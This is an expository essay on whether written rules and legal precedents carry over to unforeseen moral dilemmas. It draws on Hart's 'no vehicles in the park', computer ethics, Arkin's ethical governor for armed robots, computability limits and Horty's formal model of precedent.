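# Do rules and precedents carry over to new moral dilemmas?

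## What makes a moral dilemma new

People usually decide what is right by consulting a written rule or an earlier decision on the same question, rather than working it out from scratch. Hospitals have codes of conduct, armies have the laws of war, and courts have centuries of past judgments. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, have borrowed both methods. But people who write rules or decide cases can only consider situations they know or can imagine. Moral philosophers and legal theorists have long asked how far rules and past decisions still help in a situation nobody had in mind, and people who build these machines face the same question in practice.

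A codified rule is a norm, written down in advance, that requires, permits or forbids an act in a described type of situation, such as a school's rule of "no phones during lessons". A precedent is an earlier decision on a particular case that people treat as a reason to decide later cases in line with it. If an older child was allowed to stay up for the cup final, the younger one can reasonably cite that decision when the next final comes round. A moral dilemma is a problem in which moral considerations favour acts that a person cannot do together, as when a friend confides that he is too ill to drive safely and asks you to tell nobody. To generalise is to give correct answers on cases other than those from which a rule, decision or model came. A girl who is told not to hit her brother has generalised if she then leaves the dog alone as well, but not if she starts kicking her brother instead.

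A new dilemma, then, is a moral problem that existing rules and decisions either do not settle or settle in a way that the people who made them would reject. The second kind is easy to overlook, and the standard example comes from law.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had some standard instance about which nobody was in doubt. Around this core of settled meaning is what he called a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction alone cannot settle these cases, because someone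 must first decide whether roller skates, for example, are vehicles, and the rule does not determine that. Hart thought that a sound decision in such cases has to draw on some idea of what the law ought to be.

It can also be unclear whether a precedent applies to a case. Hart cites the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who noticed that a case may in some ways resemble cases where judges applied a rule, and in other ways resemble cases where they declined to apply it. Austin called this a "competition of opposite analogies".

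Some doubtful cases are predictable, though. The drafters of the park rule could have foreseen trouble over bicycles, just as anyone who requires headlights after dark knows that dusk will cause arguments. These cases arise from ordinary vagueness. Open texture, an idea introduced by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, means that even the most precise general term can become vague when something unforeseen comes along, so careful drafting cannot remove the risk. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer (2008) complains that a generation of law professors has treated the two terms as synonyms. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Nobody would know what to call it, or whether a law protecting goldfinches covers it.

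Later writers added an ambulance to Hart's example. Pierre Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, lists it among the many variations, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on a law blog, gives the law professor Richard Fallon's version, in which someone in the park has a bad fall or a heart attack and an ambulance is called, but it stops in front of the sign. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so the difficulty does not come from vagueness or open texture. The wording of the rule forbids the ambulance to enter, but its purpose, presumably the safety of people on foot, allows it. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, a paper on aligning artificial agents with human values, treat this as a model of a novel case, in which the people who made the rule did not anticipate the emergency and the driver ought to realise that the rule is mistaken here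 and break it.

Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in 1958, had made much the same point with a military truck in perfect working order that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer finds the truck an unfortunate choice, because one can argue that a truck that no longer goes anywhere is no longer a vehicle, in which case the words of the rule don't conflict with good sense. He prefers another of Fuller's cases, in which a passenger waiting for a late train nods off in a station where a rule prohibits sleeping. The ambulance works about as well, since it still drives and is therefore clearly a vehicle.

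Schauer thinks that in all such cases the rule's wording is clear but the law produces a bad result. That doesn't settle what the gatekeeper should do. Schauer reads Hart's later book, *The Concept of Law*, as claiming that legal rules are always subject to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. He thinks this isn't true of all law, and *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) repeats the objection. A legal system can choose to apply the words and accept occasional bad results, so that judges, bureaucrats and police officers can't rewrite rules whenever they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. This is a serious argument, and anyone who would hesitate to let a police officer amend the sign has more reason to hesitate over a machine. But it concerns who should have the power to depart from a rule, and doesn't change the fact that the patient ought to get the ambulance.

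### Three kinds of newness

"New" has meant several things already. In the mildest sense, an old rule applies to new facts. When the first electric car reached the gate of a park with a sign banning vehicles, the drafters of the sign had probably never seen one. The ban still applied, because the car was a vehicle and they would have wanted it kept out. By the definition above, this is not a new dilemma, even though the car was new.

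A case can also be new because it is unclear whether a term in a rule applies to it. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a knee-high delivery robot rolls up to the gate at walking pace. More facts about the robot would not settle whether it counts as a vehicle under the rule, so someone has to decide.

A dilemma can also be new because it raises a consideration, or a conflict between considerations, that existing rules and precedents don't address. The wording of the rules may be clear and the facts ordinary. *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) retells an example from Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus holds that justice is little more than telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks him about a man who has borrowed a knife from a friend, who now demands it back in a frenzy so that he can kill someone. The meaning of "debt" is clear, but the rule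 makes no allowance for a debt whose repayment would enable a murder.

Rules can also fail by permitting too much. Badea and Artus give an example from American football, where players invented the flying wedge, in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule prohibited it. The tactic was dangerous and dull to watch, so the sport's rule-makers banned it. Badea and Artus suggest that people may only then have realised how much they valued the skill it had driven out.

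Sartre's student is a harder case, because no drafting mistake explains it. In occupied Paris he asked Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or to join the Free French in England. Family loyalty and patriotism are ancient values, but he had no rule that ranked one above the other in his circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* argues that a moral theory faithful to the complexity of its subject will have elements that can conflict, and that any priority rules it adds are unlikely to cover every case.

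A case can be new in one sense and old in another. Ambulances were familiar in 1958, and lawmakers had long weighed emergencies against traffic rules elsewhere, so the ambulance case was new only in relation to the sign, not to the law as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives contracts under which a woman bears a child for someone else as an example of a novel perplexity. The medical facts were new, and the meaning of "mother" became unsettled once one woman could supply the egg and another give birth, but the worry about what people may sell is ancient. A dilemma is new only relative to a particular set of rules and decisions, so it makes little sense to call one new without saying whose they are.

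### Did computers create new moral problems?

Philosophers of computing spent years on a version of this question. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argues that the typical problem arises from a "policy vacuum". Computers give people new capabilities and so new choices, and often no policy covers those choices or the existing policies seem inadequate. Filling the vacuum can also require conceptual work, because the concepts involved are often confused. Moor's example is a policy for protecting computer programs, which has to settle whether a program is intellectual property that someone can own or is more like an idea or an algorithm, which nobody owns. He adds that new possibilities for action bring new values and force people to reconsider old ones, such as why intellectual property deserves protection.

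Walter Maner argued in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996) that computing creates some ethical issues that would not have arisen without it, and transforms others so thoroughly that they need separate study. He considered an issue unique to computing if it depends on some unique property of computers and has no satisfactory analogy elsewhere. A satisfactory analogy must involve a machine other than a computer and must let moral intuitions transfer readily to the case in question.

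One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that collapsed on 19 September 1989. It stored the number of days since 1 January 1900 in a 16-bit word, which could hold no number above 32,767, and that morning the count reached 32,768. Maner observes that a car's brakes do not fail when its odometer rolls over. In another example, a programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts and collects $6,000 a year, but no victim loses enough to care about. Maner also rejects the comparison between copying software and shoplifting, because the copier gets a perfect copy and leaves the owner's untouched.

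Some of these cases are much stronger evidence than others. The hospital breakdown was a new way for equipment to fail, but the duty to test equipment that patients depend on was not new, and it is hard to see what moral question remained open. The bank scheme looks like theft in small amounts. Copying is the strongest of the three, because stealing had been wrong partly because it deprived the owner, and copying leaves the owner with the original. But copying seems new partly because Maner requires the counterpart to be a machine. This excludes the most obvious counterpart, a reader who copies out a poem word for word and leaves the poet's manuscript where it was. Maner concedes that after twenty years the field had not assembled a critical mass of core issues of its own.

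Herman Tavani reviewed the debate in 2002. According to teaching notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, he argued that issues can be unique to a technology without being unique as ethical issues, and that it is a fallacy to infer one from the other. Deborah Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, framed the choice as between a "new ethics" and old issues in a new guise.

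Moor's question of whether existing rules settle a problem well is more useful to anyone deciding what to do. Whether the problem is unique to computers matters mainly to people who want to found a discipline. However, one of Maner's conclusions survives the objections. He argues that people usually approach an unfamiliar problem by drawing an analogy to a familiar one and applying the same intuitions, and that they have to find new principles when no analogy holds. If he is right, reasoning from past cases fails for the newest dilemmas.

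### The rules of war in brief

War is a good place to look for new dilemmas because soldiers work under unusually many written rules and keep receiving weapons that the people who wrote those rules never saw. Badea and Artus name military robots as the most obvious example of machines that may make morally significant decisions. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. Its central rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

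The rule of distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Another rule protects people who are out of the fight, including anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

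Rules of engagement are military orders on when and how a force may use its weapons in a given operation. They are often stricter than the law. For example, a commander may require a superior's approval for strikes near a village, even if the law would permit those strikes without it.

Some of these rules are worded in ways that leave much more room for judgement than others. "Combatant" has a clear core case, the uniformed soldier with a rifle. "Excessive" has much less of a clear core, and resembles terms that Schauer describes as all penumbra, such as a "reasonable" driving speed or the "best interests" of a child. A soldier who applies the proportionality rule therefore has to use judgement even in routine cases.

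### Where the disagreement lies

Writers commonly take one of four positions on new dilemmas. Some hold that written rules are enough if their authors make them general and state the priorities and exceptions. Others rely on precedents, which they expect to apply to new cases by analogy. Particularists deny that rules can capture moral judgement at all, because the same feature can count differently in different cases. A fourth group uses rules for recurring cases and fresh judgement for new ones.

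Some of this dispute is about concepts, but much of it depends on facts. One is how common new cases are. Gaps in the rules are tolerable if a soldier meets one new case in a whole career, but not if he meets one every week. Another is whether machines that have learned rules or cases carry them over correctly to situations outside the ones they learned from. A third is whether an agent, human or artificial, can tell that a case is new. The mixed position depends on this ability more than the other positions do, because a driver who mistakes the ambulance run for an ordinary delivery will obey the sign.

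## The case that written rules are enough

Defenders of written rules argue that a rule that leads to a bad result is badly written, and that the remedy is to write a better one. In the case of the ambulance stuck at the park gate, they would change the sign to "No vehicles, except emergency vehicles on a call." That would let in the ambulance, as well as fire engines and any kind of ambulance invented later.

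The argument begins with the generality of rules. A codified rule covers a whole type of situation from the start, including instances its drafters never saw, so the gatekeeper had no trouble applying one to the first electric car. With a precedent, which decides one case, someone must still work out what else it covers.

Defenders can add that most new cases are new combinations of familiar features. Suppose twenty features affect whether an attack is lawful, such as whether the target is armed and whether there is a school next door. If each feature can be present or absent, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. No army could decide all of these in advance, and most will never have come up before. But twenty rules, one for each feature and ranked by priority, would give an answer every time.

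Weighing the features of a case one at a time works only if each feature counts the same way whatever accompanies it, which particularists deny. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar. A customer who likes both sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may find them revolting together, so rating the ingredients separately can produce a horrible salad. Rating every possible salad isn't practical either, since thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 of them, and tasting one a second would take about 34 years. A defender of rules can add a rule against combining tomatoes with pineapple, which is a good answer as long as there are few such combinations.

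People can also read a rule before anyone acts on it, look for mistakes, try it on imagined cases, and correct one clause without changing the rest. This is much harder to do with a soldier's judgement.

The rules don't have to be perfect, either. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) say designers should aim for a robot that breaks the law less often than human soldiers do. They think programming the robot to follow the laws of war and its rules of engagement may be enough, though they warn that this may not be as simple as it sounds.

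### When rules conflict

Isaac Asimov wrote the Three Laws of Robotics, a small set of ranked rules, for his science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Lin and colleagues point out that robots in Asimov's own stories get stuck. Two people may give contradictory orders, or protecting one person may harm another. The ranking can't resolve these conflicts, because both sides fall under the same law.

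The words "through inaction" cause trouble too. A robot that took them seriously would keep interfering to prevent small risks, for example by keeping people away from X-ray machines, and would never get any work done. Asimov considered dropping the words, but then a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, watch a civilian wander into the line of fire, and let the gun run without breaking any law.

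The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross dealt with conflict differently. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs one has done, to repay kindness, to be just, to help others, to improve oneself, and to avoid harming people. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it always counts but a weightier duty can override it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this idea the most innovative element of his theory. The idea resolves Plato's example of the borrowed knife. The borrower's duty not to help with a murder outweighs his duty to return the knife, but the duty to return it still counts, so he should give it back once his friend has calmed down.

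Ross did not claim that his list of duties was complete, but it covers a lot. Even software copying, which Maner thought was very unlike theft, raises the familiar questions of whether the copier promised not to copy and whether copying harms the programmer. However, Ross did not rank the duties in a fixed order. According to the teaching notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, he held that people must judge each situation separately. A machine could therefore use his list to identify which duties apply, but not to decide what to do.

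Defeasible rules fill some of this gap. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it, so its author can write a general rule first and add exceptions and priorities later. The amended park sign might contain these:

1. A vehicle must stay out of the park.
2. An ambulance on an emergency call may enter.
3. Where rules 1 and 2 conflict, rule 2 wins.

When an ambulance arrives on a call, rules 1 and 2 both apply, but they conflict. Rule 3 resolves the conflict, so the ambulance goes in. If the crew only wants to eat lunch by the pond, rule 2 does not apply, so rule 1 keeps them out. The park could later add a rule that no vehicle may cross the old footbridge and give it priority over rule 2. An ambulance on a call would then have to take another route.

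In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. With defeasible rules, an added fact can cancel the conclusion, which is much closer to how people use rules. But someone must have thought of the exception beforehand. For a vet hurrying to an injured horse, only rule 1 applies, so the vet stays outside, and nothing in the rules indicates that this might be a mistake.

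Whoever writes the rules must also decide what happens when no rule applies. Stenseke describes a defeasible logic, by Guido Governatori and colleagues, that has two kinds of permission. An act has weak permission if no rule prohibits it, and strong permission only if a rule explicitly allows it. Weak permission is a sensible default for flying a kite in the park, but most people would want at least strong permission for firing a missile.

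### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out to put such rules into armed robots. In an interview for Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he said he had chosen a warfare robot over a babysitter robot because in war "the law is clear" about what is acceptable. The hard part, for robots and humans alike, is to understand the situation through the fog of war and then apply the rules dispassionately.

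With funding from the US Army Research Office, he and his colleagues designed what they called an ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. Their governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It can let a proposed attack through, change the weapon or the point of release, or block the attack, but it does not choose targets.

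The governor starts with the proposed action, information about the target and its surroundings, and the limits of the mission. The full design adds intelligence from a military network. The robot's sensors must also supply a measure of certainty about what the target is, and the robot may not attack if this falls below a threshold set before the mission. For each proposed action, software then turns the information into a new set of simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".

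The rules are in two stores. One holds the law of war, which persists from mission to mission and nobody can change without special two-key permission. The other holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule has a plain English description and a logical formula that the computer can evaluate. For instance, the rule on cultural property prohibits an attack if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

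The governor first checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if it breaches any of them. It then checks the obligations under the rules of engagement, and the attack can go ahead only if at least one requires it.

If the attack passes both checks, the governor looks for a way to limit collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for release positions that would destroy the target without breaching a prohibition. It estimates the casualties and damage to buildings from each position and chooses the least harmful. If even that harm is too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. A table sets the acceptable damage for each of five levels of military necessity. No collateral damage is acceptable at level one, low damage is acceptable at level two, medium damage at levels three and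 four, and high damage only at level five. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration.

The team tested a prototype in a computer simulation and described two scenarios in detail. In both, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs was hunting enemy forces inside marked kill zones. The team had set the underlying software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

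In the first scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a kill zone and the aircraft had identified them with confidence, but the system treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The governor blocked the attack and reported which rule it would have broken.

In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement required attacks on enemy convoys. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and eventually found one that spared both. The strike might still have killed the people in the taxi, but the table allowed those deaths.

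The convoy scenario supports the argument about combinations, because the governor handled the whole scenario with rules that each covered one part of it. The test was otherwise easy, since Arkin's team assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, and the people who wrote the rules also wrote the scenarios. The simulation shows that software can apply the rules in the right order, but it gives little evidence of how the software would handle situations its programmers did not anticipate.

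The demonstration shows the value of rules that people can read. Its rules put any target near a cultural landmark off limits, but they ruled out a target near a hospital only if the bomb damage would reach the hospital. The rules therefore gave a graveyard wider protection than a hospital. Someone reading them can notice this and object before any aircraft takes off.

Arkin's claim that the law is clear is harder to accept. The treaty prohibits "excessive" civilian harm, and his team could program that only by replacing the word with a table of invented limits. The rule on cultural property mentions historic monuments and buildings devoted to religion, art and science, so someone also had to decide that a cemetery counts. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin himself lists turning international agreements into a form that machines can use among the daunting problems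 that remain. The law may well be clearer for soldiers than for babysitters, but people still had to make some difficult judgements before the governor could apply it.

### When the robot refuses

In the Fondazione Bassetti interview, Arkin explains the governor's default. He starts by assuming that the robot may never fire on its own, then makes exceptions only for a very limited set of situations in which a commander obliges it to fire. He deliberately leaves out cases where firing is only permitted.

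This settles many new cases. If a situation matches no obligation, the robot holds its fire, even if nobody foresaw the situation. The designers have to list only the few things that call for an attack, not every odd thing that might happen in a war.

But the default does not help when a new case looks like an old one. Suppose an enemy convoy is on its way to surrender its weapons under a local truce agreed that morning. The obligation to attack enemy convoys applies, and if nobody has written a prohibition that covers the truce, nothing makes the governor block the attack. The robot can then kill people it should have spared, whereas a missing obligation would make it too cautious.

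Too much caution can also be wrong. Arkin says in the interview that the destruction of a robot means nothing to him, and he argues in his paper that robots can hold their fire when they are unsure because they don't need to protect themselves. This is a good reason for caution when only the robot is in danger. But one of the rules in the demonstration forbade attacks on enemy units outside the mission boundary. If the robot were guarding a clinic and gunmen just beyond that boundary were shooting at the patients, it would obey the rule, and patients it could have saved would die.

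Stenseke observes that the best way for a machine to follow the rule "do not harm others" might be to do nothing. A defender of written rules could add an obligation to protect civilians under attack, wherever the attackers are. That would help at the clinic, but it would also give the robot another reason to fire, and so another way to fire by mistake. Holding back is a terrible default for an ambulance, though it is reasonable for an aircraft hunting convoys.

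### Limits from logic

The problems so far have come from missing rules. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that a machine can fail even when it has all the information and the right answer is fixed. In their story, a villainess who claims to have reformed has written the software for a railway switch. She hands over the source code, and a guard must decide whether to release her to install it or keep her in custody. He should release her if the software would never direct a train onto a track where people are working, whatever its input, and hold her otherwise. Englert and colleagues prove that no computer could make this decision correctly for every possible program.

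The proof depends on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a contrary program that reads a program's text and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The contrary program would run forever if the tester output yes, and stop if it output no. Given its own text, the contrary program would then stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the tester can't exist.

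For any program, we can write switch software that takes an input of length *n*, runs the program for *n* steps, and sends the train towards the workers only if the program has stopped by then. Each run is short, but some input leads to disaster if and only if the program eventually stops. A guard who could always tell whether switch software is safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

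The theorem concerns a computer that must judge every possible program without error, however long it takes. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. The result also gives no reason to prefer another kind of machine to one that follows rules, since it holds for anything a computer can run, including a program that reasons from precedents or has learned from examples.

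Defenders can also question how much the theorem matters in practice. Englert and colleagues allow that the bad cases may be rare and contrived, although they add that "most" programs is surprisingly hard to define when there are infinitely many. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real switch has a finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its possible states, though for any sizeable memory this would take far too long to be practical.

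The most practical reply is the same paper's recommendation that manufacturers be required to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine even where no general method can find one. The guard could then follow the rule "no proof, no installation" and would always reach a decision. Some harmless software would fail the test, and in the story an honest engineer without a proof would stay locked up indefinitely, but only because the story allows no options besides custody and installation. A sensible guard would send her home and leave the old switch in place.

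A military version of the story has no such easy solution. Terrorists tamper with the software of driverless convoys, causing crashes that kill hundreds of people. Drones land on suspicious vehicles to inspect their software, and must stop a convoy with deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious. A drone may allow another crash if it makes no decision, but it may kill innocent passengers if it attacks every convoy without a proof.

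### Limits from computing time

A problem that a computer can solve in principle may still take too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Trying every combination of salad ingredients is intractable, because each extra ingredient roughly doubles the work.

Simple rules do very well by this standard. Stenseke notes that a machine with a stored rule for every situation could act in constant time, since it would only have to look up the answer. However, this assumes that the machine recognises the situation correctly and that the prescribed act is right in every instance of it. He considers both conditions immensely hard to meet. Arkin's fog of war makes the first difficult. For example, Lin and colleagues say a robot must not mistake a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier for an attacker.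 The original park sign fails the second condition because it keeps the ambulance out.

A more general rule can make it unnecessary to store so many answers, but it may require much more knowledge. Stenseke's example is the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. If an agent consults only its own preferences, the number of steps is at most the number of possible acts multiplied by the number of preferences, which is very small. But a judge who followed this version would never send anyone to prison, because he wouldn't want to go himself. If the agent consults everybody else's preferences instead, two possible acts and five preferences per person take 80 billion steps for eight billion people. A computer can do that many steps, but the agent would also need to know what all those people prefer, which nobody does.

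Stenseke also surveys results on the formal logics that researchers use to reason about duties. Most of those expressive enough for what people want to say about time, knowledge and action are intractable in the worst case, if standard but unproven assumptions in computer science are correct. In one such logic, no algorithm can always decide whether a set of statements is consistent. The defeasible logic by Governatori and colleagues is tractable, but it can express only simple statements, their negations, and labels for what is obligatory or permitted.

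The park rules would fit into such a language. Arkin's prototype also avoids the worst results, because it only checks fixed formulas against statements it already has, which it can do quickly. But its language has no words for "all" or "some", so a programmer cannot write a rule about every patient in a building. Other software has to look at the patients and reduce what it finds to a single statement, such as "the target is near a hospital".

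Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This should not worry Arkin or Lin and colleagues, who only want machines that behave better than soldiers. They have more trouble with his point that a rule is quick to apply because someone already did the slow work of justifying it, and anyone who follows it has to trust that the work was good and still holds. Human legal systems can redo that work. Legislators often leave a law's wording vague on purpose so that courts can settle its meaning as new situations arise, but a robot over a battlefield cannot consult a court.

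## The case that precedents extend by analogy

Defenders of precedent think an armed robot could use a record of people's past decisions as a guide, even in cases those people never considered. Unlike someone who writes a rule, someone who decides a single case can see its details and only has to get that case right. Other people can then compare later cases with it.

Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two ways of using an earlier decision. Lawyers follow it as a precedent if the new case is the same in every relevant respect, and argue from it by analogy if the new case is only similar. A court must follow a precedent unless it can distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference, or has the power to overrule it. An analogy is a non-binding reason, weighed with others, that is stronger the more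 closely the cases resemble each other.

### Casuistry

Casuistry is the practice of settling moral questions by comparing cases. Catholic theologians developed it in great detail in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, until Blaise Pascal mocked them for finding an excuse for everything. The word has been an insult ever since. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to restore casuistry's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

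Jonsen and Toulmin had both worked with a US national commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s, Jonsen as a member and Toulmin as a consultant. The members, who came from different professions and religious traditions, mostly agreed on which research was acceptable but disagreed about the principles that made it so. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of a judgement about a case than of any principle behind it. The commission's agreement is suggestive evidence for this, but committee members can also agree because they share principles they state badly, or because they want to finish the report.

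A casuist starts from a paradigm case, where hardly anyone doubts the answer, and changes the circumstances a little at a time. One of the book's historical examples is lending at interest, which the medieval Church condemned. The paradigm was a rich man who profits from lending to a hungry neighbour. But suppose the borrower is instead a merchant paying for a trading voyage, and the lender gives up a profit he could have made with the money. Casuists came to accept that he could charge for this loss. The further a case was from the paradigm, the less firmly they held their conclusions. If a case resembled two paradigms with opposite answers, they had to weigh one resemblance against the other.

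A paradigm case has authority because the answer is obviously right, whereas a legal precedent has it because a court decided the case. In the common law of England and the United States, this holds even if the court was wrong. Lamond points out that people don't usually treat their own past choices like that, and instead reconsider an earlier decision if they come to doubt it.

### What a precedent commits people to

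Suppose a parent let the older child stay up on a school night to watch the cup final because it was the final, and a year later her younger brother asks to watch the next one. Legal theorists have three main accounts of what the first decision commits the parent to.

On one account, the decision laid down a rule, such as "children may stay up for the cup final", and the rule applies to the brother as it stands. Schauer holds a version of this view. But courts routinely distinguish precedents. If the brother has a fever, the parent can send him to bed without going back on the earlier decision. Lower courts distinguish the rulings of higher courts in the same way, even though they have no power to overrule them.

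According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that distinguishes a precedent faces only two formal limits. Its narrower ruling must keep all the conditions of the earlier one, and it must still support the earlier result. For example, "Children may stay up for the final unless they have a fever" meets both limits, but "Children may stay up for the final unless it is a school night" fails the second, because the girl watched hers on a school night. Even with these limits, a precedent is an odd sort of rule, because anyone may narrow it once a good enough exception turns up.

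On the second account, only the result of the earlier case matters, not the court's reasons. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this result model as reasoning *a fortiori*, or "all the more so". A precedent settles a new case only if every difference between them leaves the new case at least as strong for the same outcome. The brother would win if his final were on a Saturday and everything else were the same. The result model rarely extends a precedent too far, but it settles few cases, because most new cases are stronger in one way and weaker in another.

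Lamond defends the third account. He treats a precedent as a decision about the balance of reasons, which later courts must accept as correct. That evening, the final outweighed every reason on the other side, including school the next day. The parent may rely on the fever, which is a new consideration, but not on school, which was outweighed the first time.

### Horty's reason model

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, turned this third account into a formal model, described at book length in Horty (2025). The model represents cases by their factors, which are features that favor one side of the decision.

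The facts of a case are a set of factors, *X*. A reason for a side is a set of one or more factors that favour that side. A decided case has three parts, (*X*, *R*, *s*), where *s* is the winning side and *R* is the reason the court gave, whose factors must all be in *X*. The court does not have to cite every factor that favours the winner.

Let *L* be all the factors in *X* that favour the losing side. When the court decides for *s* because of *R*, it ranks *R* above *L*. It follows that every reason *V* for *s* that contains *R* ranks above every reason *W* contained in *L*, written *W* < *V*.

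A case base is the set of decided cases that a court, person or program reasons from. It is inconsistent if its decisions establish both *W* < *V* and *V* < *W* for some pair of reasons. A court that starts with a consistent case base may decide a new case either way, for any reason present in the facts, as long as the case base stays consistent.

Horty prefers to describe courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, but readers can still think of precedents as rules that courts can narrow. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he proves that a model that treats them this way, with suitable limits on narrowing, is equivalent to his own.

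### The soldier who put down his weapon

Suppose an enemy soldier in uniform has laid down his weapon and raised his hands. A commander decides to hold fire because the soldier has laid down his weapon. Two factors favour holding fire, "weapon laid down" and "hands raised". One factor, "enemy uniform", favours firing. The decision therefore establishes:

{enemy uniform} < {weapon laid down}

A second soldier, also in enemy uniform, has laid down his weapon but has not raised his hands. The commander could cite only the uniform as a reason to fire, and that would establish {weapon laid down} < {enemy uniform}. This contradicts the precedent, so he must hold fire. It makes no difference that this soldier's hands are not raised, because the commander did not rely on raised hands in the first case. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes such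 uncited factors on the winning side as dispensable.

A third soldier in enemy uniform has laid down his weapon but is advancing on the position, which also favours firing. The commander can hold fire because the soldier has laid down his weapon, which establishes {enemy uniform, advancing} < {weapon laid down}. He can also fire because the soldier is advancing, which establishes {weapon laid down} < {advancing}. Neither ranking contradicts the precedents, so both outcomes are open, though the uniform alone can't be his reason for firing.

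The three accounts give different answers in cases like these. In the table, the rule account treats "if he has laid down his weapon, hold fire" as a rule without exceptions. The table also includes a wounded soldier, whose wound is a factor in favor of holding fire, and a soldier who raises his hands but keeps his weapon.

| Facts of the new case | Rule | Result | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon laid down, hands raised, wounded, enemy uniform | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
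| Weapon laid down, enemy uniform | Hold fire | Open | Hold fire |
| Weapon laid down, enemy uniform, advancing | Hold fire | Open | Open |
| Hands raised, enemy uniform | Open | Open | Open |

The precedent constrains the commander more under the reason model than under the result model, but still leaves the commander free to respond to the advance, which seems about right. However, a man walking over with empty hands may be coming to surrender, which would make his advance a reason to hold fire. The basic model can't represent this, because each factor always favours the same side.

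### When precedent has run out

The example gives a test for whether the precedents settle a new case. We add the case to the case base with one outcome, then with the other instead, and check each version for contradictions. If only one outcome is consistent, the precedents require it. If either outcome would be consistent, the precedents don't settle the case, and someone has to make a fresh judgement.

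A computer can run the test more quickly by checking each precedent in turn. A precedent settles a new case if its reason is present there and the new case has no factor favoring the other side that the precedent lacked. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of precedents, so the test is easily tractable in Stenseke's sense. A defender of precedent can fairly claim this as an advantage over the more expressive logics of duty.

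When no precedent settles whether to fire, the model doesn't determine the answer, but the commander can still look for analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of consenting to a tattoo, which is similar enough to consenting to a decorative branding that if the law allows one, it should probably allow the other. Whatever the commander decides then becomes a precedent. If he holds fire on the advancing soldier because of the weapon, the next soldier who advances in the same way is safe.

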